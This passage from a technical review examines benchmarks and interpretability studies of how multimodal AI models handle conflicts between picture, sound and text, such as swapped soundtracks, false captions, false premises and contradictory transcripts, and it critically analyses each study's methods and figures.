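In the second part of the benchmark, Ye and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill or thunder, and asked the models to describe what they saw and heard. An AI grader scored the picture and sound parts of each description from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.32 for the picture and 1.02 for the sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 and 2.83. The researchers give no scores for the same videos with their original soundtracks, so it's unclear how much of the gap between picture and sound scores comes from the conflict.

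Selvakumar and colleagues compared 250 clips whose picture and sound matched with 250 swapped clips, which paired dissimilar picture and sound. When describing the sound, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on the matched clips and 23% on the swapped ones. Two other open models also scored low on the swapped clips, MiniCPM-o 2.6 at 22.1% and VideoLLaMA 2.1 at 34.1%.

Two examples illustrate these low scores. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child talking. Asked what it could hear, Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct" and also mentioned a child speaking and some music. Its answer therefore combined part of the real soundtrack with a sound inferred from the picture. In another clip, with a soundtrack of accelerating vehicles, the model reported a man speaking into a microphone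 and described the flowers and champagne on his table.

The fall from 60% to 23% probably overstates the effect of the misleading picture, because the swap also removed a matching picture that had contributed to the 60%.

### When the soundtrack is speech

All of these swaps use noises, music or incidental speech. C3PO, the benchmark by Mukherjee and colleagues that includes the misleading narrator, adds soundtracks with spoken claims. It has about 3,400 samples in 25 templates. Some templates require a model to combine evidence from several modalities, while others contain a deliberate contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and the missing material to go with real videos, images and recordings, and speech and image generators turned that material into files. Models answer in a few words, and Qwen3-Omni judges whether each answer matches the reference.

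C3PO also covers newer models than MMA-Bench does. The table shows accuracy on the whole benchmark and on the template groups that use video and audio but no still image.

| Model | Whole benchmark | Combining video and audio | Contradiction between video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.17% | 74.04% | 64.99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.46% | 77.08% | 61.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.99% | 72.76% | 65.34% |
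| Qwen3-Omni | 43.98% | 53.23% | 36.74% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27.81% | 29.01% | 12.02% |

All five models did worse on questions where video and audio contradicted each other than on questions that required combining the two. On the contradictions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the researchers ran each Gemini model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The contradictions were easier when a still image supported either the video or the audio, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.62% with such an image.

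Many of the errors go in the opposite direction from those in MMA-Bench, with models following the sound over the picture. In one sample, a rider descends a sandy slope on a board and flips forward. The narrator says the front of the board snapped off, but the video shows that it stayed intact and its nose dug into the sand. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the narrator's explanation. On one template, in which the background sound doesn't fit the scene, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 52% of the open models' failures to dominance by audio.

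The figures for false causes are harder to interpret. Text or prior expectations reportedly account for 67% of those failures and audio for 18%, but the boundary between these categories is unclear because a narrator's words can influence a model much as written text does. The classification also has no category for video, and for one template the published shares add up to only half of the failures. The rider's case still shows that visual dominance isn't universal. A narrator supplies an answer in words, much as a false caption does, whereas a model has to infer an answer from a bark.

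The wording of the narration makes a large difference. Ten open models averaged 5.5% on the template with false causes and 61.6% on one in which the narrator includes a disclaimer, for example that a ruler on screen is only illustrative. Both templates contain contradictory audio, but in the second the narrator indicates which evidence to discount, and a still image can settle the answer.

C3PO is the only one of these benchmarks with a human baseline. Three people answered 250 of the questions, one person per question, and were right 88.64% of the time, about 15 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is approximate because the human sample had a more even mix of templates and difficulty levels than the full benchmark, and participants were told that some samples contained conflicts. Gemini models may also have had an advantage, since a Gemini model wrote the material.

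Chen and colleagues expect that most people could ignore the distractor in MMA-Bench with some effort. That is plausible for a bell and a bark, but nobody has reported a score for people tested under the same conditions as the models. Tests of recent models are also incomplete. The newest models in Chen and colleagues' published comparison are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, so it doesn't show how the Gemini 3 models handle plain soundtrack swaps. There are no published results on MMA-Bench, AV-ConfuseBench or C3PO for Qwen3.5-Omni or any OpenAI model.

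### A model that follows the sound

In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias in LAVCap, a clip-captioning model built on a language model. LAVCap had been trained on AudioCaps, a set of YouTube clips with human descriptions of their sounds. The researchers blanked, silenced or replaced one stream at a time and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. They then retrained the model on captions covering both picture and sound, and repeated the tests with references that also covered both.

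| Change to the clip | Fall in CIDEr, trained on sound captions | Fall in CIDEr, trained on captions of both |
|---|---|---|
| Silence instead of the sound | 59% | 79% |
| Sound from another clip | 83% | 79% |
| Black image instead of the picture | 15% | 97% |
| Picture from another clip | 30% | 93% |

In the first version, damaging the sound lowered the score far more than damaging the picture. This conflicts with the MMA-Bench results less than it seems to, because the AudioCaps references describe sounds. Sound is in effect the queried stream, and a model that captions sounds correctly should do badly when it receives the wrong ones. The result still shows that a model built on a language model can rely mainly on the soundtrack. The picture had some influence too, since an unrelated picture lowered the score twice as much as a black one.

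Ishikawa and colleagues describe the retrained model as more balanced, but in their results, losing the picture now lowers its performance more than losing the sound. Part of this change comes from the test itself, because a caption written without the picture can't match references that describe it. The blank images may also have disrupted the model in a more basic way, since it did even worse with a black image than with a picture from the wrong clip.

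The training captions affected what LAVCap described. The version trained only on sound captions scored 0.204 on the new references, compared with 0.665 for the retrained version. Both versions had the same architecture, so the bias towards sound can't be a fixed result of how the model combines its inputs.

### Preference for the picture or poor hearing?

Chen and colleagues give two explanations for wrong answers about swapped soundtracks. In their main analysis, they describe an over-reliance on vision, but when discussing the additional models, they suspect the cause is weak audio representations rather than a preference for the picture.

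There is good evidence that both models recognize sounds poorly even with no conflicting picture. With black frames and the original sound, Qwen3-Omni-30B identified 44.68% of the sounds and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only 33.74%. The clips don't explain these low scores, since Qwen2.5-Omni identified most of the swapped sounds after the researchers retrained it.

A rough calculation helps to separate the two causes of error, relying on the picture and failing to recognise the sound. Suppose a model answers each sound question from one stream only, uses the picture in a share p of cases, and recognises sounds with accuracy h. On misaligned clips, only answers taken from the sound can be right, so its accuracy is (1 − p)h. On aligned clips, answers taken from the picture can also be right, which adds p times its accuracy on pictures. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two scores differ by 35.42 points and picture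 accuracy is 97.90%, which gives p = 0.36. Its score on misaligned clips then gives h = 0.39. On these assumptions, both causes would contribute heavily, since the model answers from the picture about a third of the time and recognises only about four sounds in ten when it uses the sound.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, the same calculation gives p = 0.28 and h = 0.35. The estimate of h is close to the 33.74% measured with black frames. For Qwen3-Omni, the predicted h is 0.27, well below the measured 44.68%, so this model can't simply be following one stream or the other. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 44.68% with no picture to 14.58% with a contradictory one, a loss of about two-thirds. Poor sound recognition alone can't explain a loss that large, because the sounds were just as hard to recognise without the picture.

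Tests with black frames may underestimate how well a model can recognize sounds. When Qwen2.5-Omni received black frames and a question about the picture, it named the original class for 45.28% of the clips, with only the soundtrack as evidence. When asked about the sound instead, it named that class for only 33.74%. The model had therefore extracted information from the soundtrack that it failed to use when asked about the sound.

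The captioning results of Selvakumar and colleagues point the same way. They could recover 61.4% of the sounds from Qwen2.5-Omni's internal representations, while its captions for swapped clips scored 23%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the caption score also penalizes invented sounds, while the internal measure counts only how many real ones are present. Still, the large gap suggests that much of the information about the sound enters the model but doesn't reach the answer.

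A more direct test would use only soundtracks that a model identifies correctly with a black screen, and pair them with contradictory pictures. Any new errors would then come from the pictures, and the share of errors in which the model named the visible object would show how often it had answered from the picture instead of the sound.

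## What happens when the text contradicts the recording?

A caption, the question itself, or a transcript or description of the audio can be wrong about the recording. In all these cases, models often follow the text instead of the recording. How often they do this depends on the model, whether the question is about the picture or the sound, and what the prompt says about the text.

### A false caption beside the question

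Chen and colleagues ran their false-caption test on the aligned clips of MMA-Bench, with captions such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 76.68% to 37.81% on picture questions and from 46.60% to 11.98% on sound questions. The one-word captions lowered both scores well below those for clips with swapped soundtracks, where the sound contradicts the picture.

Some stronger models lost little accuracy on picture questions when the text contradicted the recording. Qwen3-Omni-30B lost 0.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.9, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 16.9 and ChatBridge lost 29.9. On sound questions, all four lost accuracy, by up to 22.7 points.

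Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely most on text, then on the picture and least on the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni's results fit that ranking, but the other four models' results fit it less well. A contradictory picture lowered their scores on sound questions by 34 to 48 points, more than the false caption did for any of them. However, the two tests aren't equally hard, because the picture and the sound both still support the right answer when the caption is false, but only the sound does when the picture is contradictory. A fairer comparison would combine the false caption with black frames.

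A caption might also do harm simply by adding irrelevant text. To test this, the researchers added 10,000 random tokens to the prompt instead. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 63.65% on picture questions and 34.75% on sound questions, so it lost about a third as much as it had with the caption. The caption's content must therefore account for most of the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost at most 10.4 points with the random tokens. Qwen3-Omni, which had almost ignored the false caption on picture questions, lost a great deal of accuracy, and ChatBridge failed completely. (The paper places the tokens after the question in one passage and before it in another, so the effect of their position is unclear.)

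### A false premise inside the question

Nguyen and colleagues built their benchmark, IMAVB, from 500 unedited film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip has two questions about the picture and two about the sound, and in each pair one question has a true premise and the other a false one. For the scene with the maroon polo shirt, the question about the picture is what colour dress the woman in the doorway is wearing, and the false version describes the shirt as blue. The question about the sound is what a man says next while a delicate string melody swells, and the false version mentions a loud drumbeat instead.

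The model chooses from four possible answers, plus one option for an incorrect visual detail in the question and one for an incorrect audio detail. A language model wrote the questions from machine-made captions. The researchers then checked all 2,000 and corrected 63, but didn't have several people judge each item independently.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the options in a fixed order. When a question has a false premise, an answer is correct only if it rejects the right kind of detail.

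| Model | Picture, true premise | Sound, true premise | Picture, false premise | Sound, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
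| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Random guessing among the six options would catch about 17% of false premises. Seven of the eight open models caught fewer than that, and four of those seven never caught a false premise about the sound. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more but answered fewer of the ordinary questions. When the researchers shuffled the options, Qwen3-Omni's detection of false visual premises fell to 43.5%, while Gemini's stayed at 91.9%, so part of Qwen3-Omni's result was due to the order of the options.

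These scores don't show exactly how often a model rejects a true premise, because a model that answers an ordinary question wrongly may have chosen one of the other three content options instead. Gemini wrongly rejected the premise in at most 49.8% of the ordinary picture questions and 46.2% of the ordinary sound questions. The researchers measured this error directly only for the open models, using a simpler version of the test that asks whether the description in the question is true or false. Qwen3-Omni wrongly called 36.6% of accurate visual descriptions and 49.8% of accurate sound descriptions false, assuming all its replies were in the required form. Qwen2.5-Omni made this mistake on only 4.6% and 1.0%, but it also accepted nearly every false description.

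Balanced accuracy on this simpler test was between 50% and 61% for the picture and between 50% and 56% for the sound. Even when asked directly, the open models were therefore little better than a coin toss at checking a description. (Nguyen and colleagues argue from the models' hidden states that many of them nevertheless register the mismatch internally.)

An explicit warning that the premise might be wrong helped some models. Qwen2.5-Omni's detection of false visual premises rose from 16.0% to 40.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell by only 6 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure as resistant to prompting. That seems too strong for this model's results on visual premises, but it fits the results on audio premises, where detection rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

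Removing the picture raised Qwen3-Omni's detection of false premises about the sound by 14.4 points, which is consistent with the picture distracting it. The other open models improved by a point or less, or got worse. Detection also varied with the subject of the claim. Gemini caught about 60% of false claims about the type of sound but 28% of those about background music, although the music figure comes from only 29 questions.

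Missing a false premise is sometimes harmless. The woman's dress is red whatever colour the shirt is, so a model that answers "red" has found the right woman and the right colour, even though its answer is scored as wrong. The failure matters more when the false detail changes the answer, or when the user later relies on that detail.

### A description or transcript that contradicts the audio

The most extreme results come from models that receive audio and text but no video. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) introduces MCR-Bench, which has 3,000 samples of everyday sounds, emotional speech and non-speech vocal sounds. Each recording comes with a correct, false or irrelevant description. GPT-4o wrote the correct and false descriptions from the question and its answer. For example, if the question is whether people are speaking and the answer is yes, the false description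 states that no one is speaking. The prompt warns that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

The researchers tested six audio-language models, one of them in two sizes. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio was right 87.5% of the time without a text description, 100% with a correct one and 1.5% with a false one. Audio-Flamingo2 was least affected, but its accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 35.3%. On questions about emotion, six of the seven versions scored 0.1% or less with false descriptions. The researchers measured confidence in two models and found it about as high with false descriptions as with correct ones, so a confidence threshold would not have removed these errors.

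Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, examined whether a model that follows contradictory text would have chosen the right answer without it. They tested five models on four tasks, keeping the audio and removing only the contradictory text. In 64.1% of the conflicts, removing the text changed the model's preference from the answer the text supported to the one the audio supported.

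Wang and colleagues tried three prompts on Qwen2-Audio. When the text falsely described everyday sounds, asking the model to think step by step raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 2.2%, and telling it to prioritize the audio raised it to 1.8%. Warning it about its tendency to rely on text raised accuracy the most, to 6.9% according to the results table, though the body of the paper gives 17.4%. None of the prompts raised its score on emotion above zero.

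Fine-tuning helped more. The researchers used LoRA to train Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 everyday-sound and emotional-speech examples whose descriptions contradicted the recordings. With false descriptions, its accuracy rose to 42.1% on everyday sounds and 43.8% on emotion. On vocal sounds, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. Much of the resistance it learned was apparently specific to the tasks in its training.

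#### Speech in eight languages

A false description in MCR-Bench states a wrong answer outright. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested a subtler conflict by pairing recorded speech with a transcript that had one detail changed. A speaker might mention his three daughters while the transcript has two, and the model must choose between "three" and "two". The test includes 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and instructs the model to answer from the recording.

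| Model | Correct with speech alone | Followed the transcript in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Each question has only two options, so a model that misrecognizes the speech will pick the transcript's answer. Such mistakes can explain some of the errors, but each model chose the transcript's answer at least two and a half times as often as it answered incorrectly when given only the speech.

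As a control, Billa replaced the speech with a transcript made by Whisper, a speech-recognition system, so that the models had to choose between two texts. Gemini then followed the altered text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. The control left out the 7% of recordings in which Whisper got the crucial detail wrong, and these may have been harder for the other models too. But their omission can't explain the gap. Even if Gemini, when given the speech, had followed the altered text on all of those recordings, it would still have done so on more than 10% of the rest.

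Language made a large difference. Gemini followed the transcript in 8.1% of English conflicts and 31.8% of Chinese ones, though its accuracy on speech alone was almost the same (97.7% and 96.2%). GPT-4o's rates were 11.3% and 42.8%. Qwen2-Audio followed the transcript more often in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%). Native speakers checked small samples in English, Japanese and Portuguese only, so faulty Chinese questions could account for part of the difference.

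The wording of the prompt also mattered. On the English and Japanese conflicts, Gemini followed the transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning. The rate fell to 7.9% with an instruction to ignore the transcript completely, and to 3.8% with a description of the transcript as deliberately corrupted. An instruction to transcribe the speech first raised the rate to 33.0%. Billa takes this to mean that transcription strengthens the model's reliance on text. But the standard reply format puts the answer first, so the model may not have transcribed anything before choosing.

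Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on a mixture of conflicting and matching pairs, then tested it on kinds of altered detail that were not in the training data. Applying LoRA to the language model cut the rate at which Ultravox followed the transcript from 49.4% to 25.5%. Training only the layers that connect the audio encoder to the language model raised that rate to 75.9%. In both versions, accuracy on speech alone fell from 80.1% to about 55%, close to guessing.

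The LoRA result is odd because the model now chose the spoken answer in about 75% of conflicts but in only 56% of cases without a transcript, so it was more accurate with a wrong transcript than with none. Billa suggests a trade-off between choosing the right source and understanding speech. The model may instead have learned to pick whichever option the transcript contradicted. In Billa's test prompts, only the conflict cases include the warning about errors, so if the training examples had the same wording, the model could have used the warning as a cue to do this. That shortcut doesn't easily explain why the rate fell to 7.6% in English but stayed at 49.8% in Chinese.

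### When trusting the text is reasonable

Most people who add a caption or a transcript do so because it is true and useful. In Billa's study, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.6% when it was given a correct transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on text over sound as a central failure of these models, but a model that ignored all such text would lose this benefit.

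If a model can't tell which descriptions are wrong, it should follow whichever source is right more often. Qwen2-Audio answers 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds correctly from the audio, so it should follow the descriptions only if more than 87.5% of them are correct. It recognises only 41.8% of emotions from speech, so for emotions it should follow the descriptions even if only half of them are correct. Following the text is much harder to defend in Billa's test, where Gemini is told in the prompt which source to use and understands nearly all the speech.

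The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio, which made correct descriptions less useful. The last column of the table shows how large the share of false descriptions must be before the fine-tuned model would be more accurate than the original, assuming every description is either correct or false.

| Task | Accuracy with correct descriptions, before and after | Accuracy with false descriptions, before and after | Break-even share of false descriptions |
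|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 100.0%, 90.9% | 1.5%, 42.1% | 18% |
| Emotion in speech | 100.0%, 60.6% | 0.0%, 43.8% | 47% |
| Vocal sounds | 99.8%, 96.2% | 11.8%, 17.7% | 38% |

The fine-tuning would lower accuracy on all three tasks for a service whose users are wrong one time in twenty. It would make more sense for a service that checks claims about recordings, where false descriptions are common and accepting one is a serious error.

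Billa didn't test whether models follow the transcript when told to, so a low rate of following it could also come from a general distrust of transcripts. A test therefore has to include correct text as well as false text. *When Text Misleads* (2026) includes both in ContraTalk, a benchmark of recorded dialogues with transcripts. It measures how often a model picks the wrong answer suggested by the transcript when the transcript contradicts the recording, and how often the model still answers correctly when the two agree.

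## Where inside the model does the right evidence get lost?

A model that answers "church bell" when asked about the barking may have failed to recognise the bark, or it may have recognised the bark but based its answer on something else. The remedy depends on which happened, since the model needs to get better at identifying sounds in the first case and to learn when to use them in the second. The scores on swapped soundtracks suggested that both problems occur, so researchers have examined what open models compute between the input and the answer.

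### Where attention goes

A modality's attention share is the sum of the attention weights its tokens receive. Chen and colleagues calculated these shares for 100 random clips from MMA-Bench. Across all layers, text tokens received an average of 81.29% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56.29% in VideoLLaMA 2.

The researchers link these high shares to the damage done by false captions. However, the question comes after the recording in the sequence, so its tokens can take up information about the picture and sound in early layers. Later layers that attend to the question may then be using the recording indirectly, so a share of 81.29% doesn't mean that four-fifths of the answer came from the text.

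To compare picture and sound directly, Chen and colleagues left out the text tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. They then measured how much attention shifted between the question about the picture and the question about the sound. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

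For visual tokens, μ₁ is the mean attention they receive when the question is about the picture, and μ₂ is the mean when it is about the sound. The two sets of measurements have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂. If the means were 0.60 and 0.50 and the pooled standard deviation were 0.20, d would be 0.5, a shift half as large as the typical variation. If the question did not change the mean attention, d would be zero. Chen and colleagues calculated d for every layer, then did the same for audio tokens, subtracting in the same order. A model that attends more to a stream when the question is about it therefore has a positive d for visual tokens and a negative d for audio tokens.

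Qwen2.5-Omni had this pattern. Its attention shifted more on misaligned clips than on aligned ones, and the shift peaked around layer 17 for visual tokens and layer 22 for audio tokens, out of 28. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model determines which stream to rely on in these deeper layers. In VideoLLaMA 2, the shift was almost the same for aligned and misaligned clips. The soundtrack swap still lowered both models' accuracy by about 20 points on each question, so Qwen2.5-Omni's stronger attention shift during a conflict evidently did not protect it from the distractor.

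Selvakumar and colleagues tracked attention in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni while it described clips. Audio tokens received 40% to 50% of the attention in the first few layers and almost none after that. Visual tokens received 20% to 40% in layers 15 to 30. The model seems to stop using the sound early and rely on the picture, but attention weights can be misleading.

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied the same version of the model on ordinary clips of people talking. When the model produced the letter of its answer, its attention to the picture jumped at layer 31 of 36, but nearly all of it went to a few visual tokens, usually the first in a frame. These tokens were attention sinks, which receive large weights because of their extreme internal values rather than any useful content.

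The researchers then blocked attention to the recording from layer 31 onwards. Accuracy stayed at 42.24% when the answer position could not attend to the video, and was 42.52% when no text token could attend to either the video or the audio. The late attention to the video had therefore contributed nothing to accuracy. Even a large attention weight has little effect if the attended token's value vector contains nothing relevant.

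Cohen's d is less vulnerable to this problem than a raw share because subtracting one mean from the other cancels out a sink that attracts the same weight for both questions. The sink can still increase the standard deviation, though, and d, like a raw share, measures only where attention goes.

### What a probe can read

After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector that contains what the model has computed for that token so far. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used probes on IMAVB, their set of film clips with true and false premises, to test whether models detect a false premise internally even when their answers accept it.

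A separate probe, trained for each layer, classified premises as true or false from the hidden state of the last token before the answer. All questions about a given clip were in either the training data or the test data, so no probe was tested on a clip it had seen in training. The table shows the percentage of premises that the probe at the best layer classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The last row shows the result for a classifier that used only the text of the question.

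| Information available to the classifier | Picture | Picture, after removing text features | Sound | Sound, after removing text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA's hidden states | 82.8 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states | 79.4 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6's hidden states | 81.2 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Video-SALMONN-2's hidden states | 82.5 | 80.7 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
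| Qwen3-Omni's hidden states | 83.4 | 79.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| Words of the question only | 73.4 | – | 71.4 | – |

Except for Qwen3-Omni, these models almost never rejected a false premise in their answers. Nguyen and colleagues call this a representation–action gap and conclude that the models fail more at acting on the mismatch than at detecting it.

The last row weakens that conclusion for sound. A language model wrote the false premises, and many could apparently be identified from their wording alone. On sound, the classifier that had only the question beat the probes for all five models in the table and for two of the other three, OmniVinci and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni. So there is little evidence that these models had detected the false claims about sound.

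The evidence for the picture is stronger. After the researchers removed the components of the hidden states that predicted a numerical summary of the question's meaning, the probes still beat the word-based classifier by 3 to 7 points. Some of that advantage could come from wording that the summary doesn't capture. Training the same probe on questions without the clip would be a cleaner test.

The eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, had probe scores of nearly 100% at its second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the raw output of its encoders. That can't be right, because the encoders process only the clip, which is the same for the true and false versions of a question. Some unnoticed difference in how the model received the two versions seems more likely. The researchers leave Baichuan out of their main comparison of picture and sound.

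In the six other models of about 7 billion parameters, a single probe for both kinds of premise was most accurate at layers 14 to 17, at 70% to 72%. By the final layer, its accuracy had fallen to between 63% and 66%, losing a quarter to two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. This is consistent with a signal that fades before it can affect the answer. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the decline doesn't prove that the fading caused the errors.

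To test whether the signal could improve the answers, Nguyen and colleagues used a probe's output to raise the scores of the two options that reject the premise. Qwen2.5-Omni's detection of false premises rose from about 8% to 51%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 67% to 55.5%. The hidden states evidently contain something that helps to identify false premises. But the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same benchmark, so it could have relied partly on the same telltale wording. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model had compared the premise with the film.

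### Reading predictions layer by layer

The logit lens applies the language model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. It needs no trained classifier, but it can miss information that an earlier layer stores in a different form than the last layer does.

Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the audio tokens and found words such as "drill", "engine" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Most of the meaningful words appeared in the last five layers. Sources of sound appeared more consistently than actions, and descriptions such as "rock music" appeared rarely. The researchers then used a language model to check what share of the real sounds were among these words. The share was 61.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 75.4% for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 59.9% for VideoLLaMA 2.1, each far above the score of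 the model's captions for swapped clips.

The internal scores are probably too high. A ten-second clip has about 250 audio tokens, and each can yield a different word in every layer. The measure counts the real sounds that these words name but doesn't penalize wrong words. Scoring the same words against the captions of an unrelated clip would show how many matches arise by chance. Still, when the picture shows a helicopter and the soundtrack contains a crying baby, the word "baby" is unlikely to come from the picture.

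Nguyen and colleagues used the lens to track the probability of the correct answer option. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this probability reached 0.69 when the premise about the picture was true but only 0.12 when it was false, less than the 0.17 expected from a random choice among six options. A probe could often identify the false premise, but the model was never close to choosing the option that rejects it. Among the eight models, only Qwen3-Omni reached a high probability for false visual premises, at 0.83, and it usually rejected them. These results don't fit the researchers' description of a correct answer that is readable midway and then lost.

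Some of the lens results also look unreliable. OmniVinci answered most of the ordinary questions about the picture correctly, yet the lens never gave the correct option a probability above 0.005. The lens should match the model's output at the final layer, so the researchers may have tracked a different token from the one the model outputs, such as the answer letter without a preceding space.

### Blocking the picture

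Selvakumar and colleagues also used attention knockout, which stops some tokens from using information from others in chosen layers. If the output changes, the blocked connection must have contributed to the original output. While the model described what it heard, they blocked the words of its description from using information from either the audio or the visual tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

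On matched clips, blocking either stream lowered the score for the sound by about 10%. On swapped clips, blocking the audio in the deepest layers lowered it by up to half, while blocking the picture in those layers raised it by about 50% in relative terms, nearly to the level for matched clips. When the model described the picture instead, blocking the audio had no effect. The picture therefore interfered with descriptions of the sound, but not the reverse. Blocking the picture on swapped clips also improved VideoLLaMA 2.1 greatly and MiniCPM-o 2.6 to a lesser extent.

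This is the most direct evidence that the picture causes errors inside the model, because the soundtrack was the same with and without the block. But the score also penalises invented sounds, so part of the rise could come from the model reporting fewer of those, such as the noise of a visible but inaudible helicopter, rather than from more real ones.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues used the same technique on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, blocking attention in seven layers at a time and measuring the change in the probability of the chosen answer. Picture and sound influenced each other mainly in the early and middle layers. Information from both then passed to the question tokens, and in the late layers from the question tokens to the answer position. Blocking the answer position's direct access to the picture or the sound made little difference. The model used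 both picture and sound for questions about what someone said, but mainly the picture for questions about visible actions.

The two studies used the same 3-billion-parameter model but reached different conclusions about whether the picture still matters in the last layers. This may be because the tasks differed. To choose a letter, the model needs only the information already collected in the question tokens, but to write a description it may need new details from the recording for each word. Another possible reason is that Suharitdamrong and colleagues used clips with their original soundtracks.

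MMA-Bench asks for a single class, which is closer to choosing a letter than to writing a description. If models produce that class by the same route as a letter, the picture could displace the sound while information is passing into the question tokens, and blocking the picture in the last layers would be too late to prevent it. Attention knockout on MMA-Bench's misaligned clips would test this.

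### Commitment to a preferred answer

A model's answer may also depend little on either stream. Sudheer and colleagues call this prior dominance, in which the late layers settle on an answer pattern that the model already tends to produce. VideoLLaMA 2 began 42 of 59 descriptions with some version of "A person is playing a musical instrument", even when neither the picture nor the sound supported it.

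The logit lens showed that, on the 1,281 contradictory items, the model's top prediction stopped changing after about layer 25.5 of 28, both in the original model and in the three retrained versions. The tracked answer had little probability before layer 18.

Sudheer and colleagues also tested individual attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. When they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, errors became more common for 21 heads, all in layers 15 to 18. They infer that the model detects the conflict in these layers and then overrides it.

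The evidence for this sequence is weak. The head test used 100 items and included any head that changed the score by one percentage point, so a single altered reply could determine whether a head was included. The researchers count a reply as an error if it does not exactly match "yes" or "no", so some of these heads may affect the format of the answer rather than the detection of conflict. They also looked for heads whose removal would reduce errors and found none, though one might expect some if a few heads were producing the preferred answer.

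The late commitment may be normal behaviour, since a model has to settle on an answer somewhere and layer 25 leaves plenty of earlier layers for comparing the streams. Repeating the measurement on matched clips would show whether conflict changes the timing. The correct answer to nearly all the contradictory items is "no", so a preference for "no" is also hard to distinguish from a correct judgement. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two groups of layers is only correlational. They suggest weakening the preferred answer in layers 20 to 24 to see whether the model then relies more on the recording.

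### Where the studies agree

All three studies that examine hidden states under conflicting inputs report signs of relevant information that doesn't determine the answer. The evidence is strongest for swapped soundtracks, where both the logit lens and the knockout results suggest that the model partly encodes sounds it leaves out of its answers. Nguyen et al. and Sudheer et al. both find signs of a mismatch around the middle of the network, but they use different measures, and each result has a plausible alternative explanation.

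Poor perception may also contribute. With a black screen, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified only about a third of the sounds in MMA-Bench, so it missed the rest even without a conflicting picture. The studies also don't identify a single source of interference. Depending on the task, it could be the picture, the text or a habitual answer.

### Why the picture may have an advantage

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that training gives pictures their advantage over sound. Developers often add audio input to models that can already process images, or train them on examples dominated by images and text. To test this, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives pictures but no sound. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the audio, and at each word they gave Qwen2.5-VL the picture, the instruction and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far.

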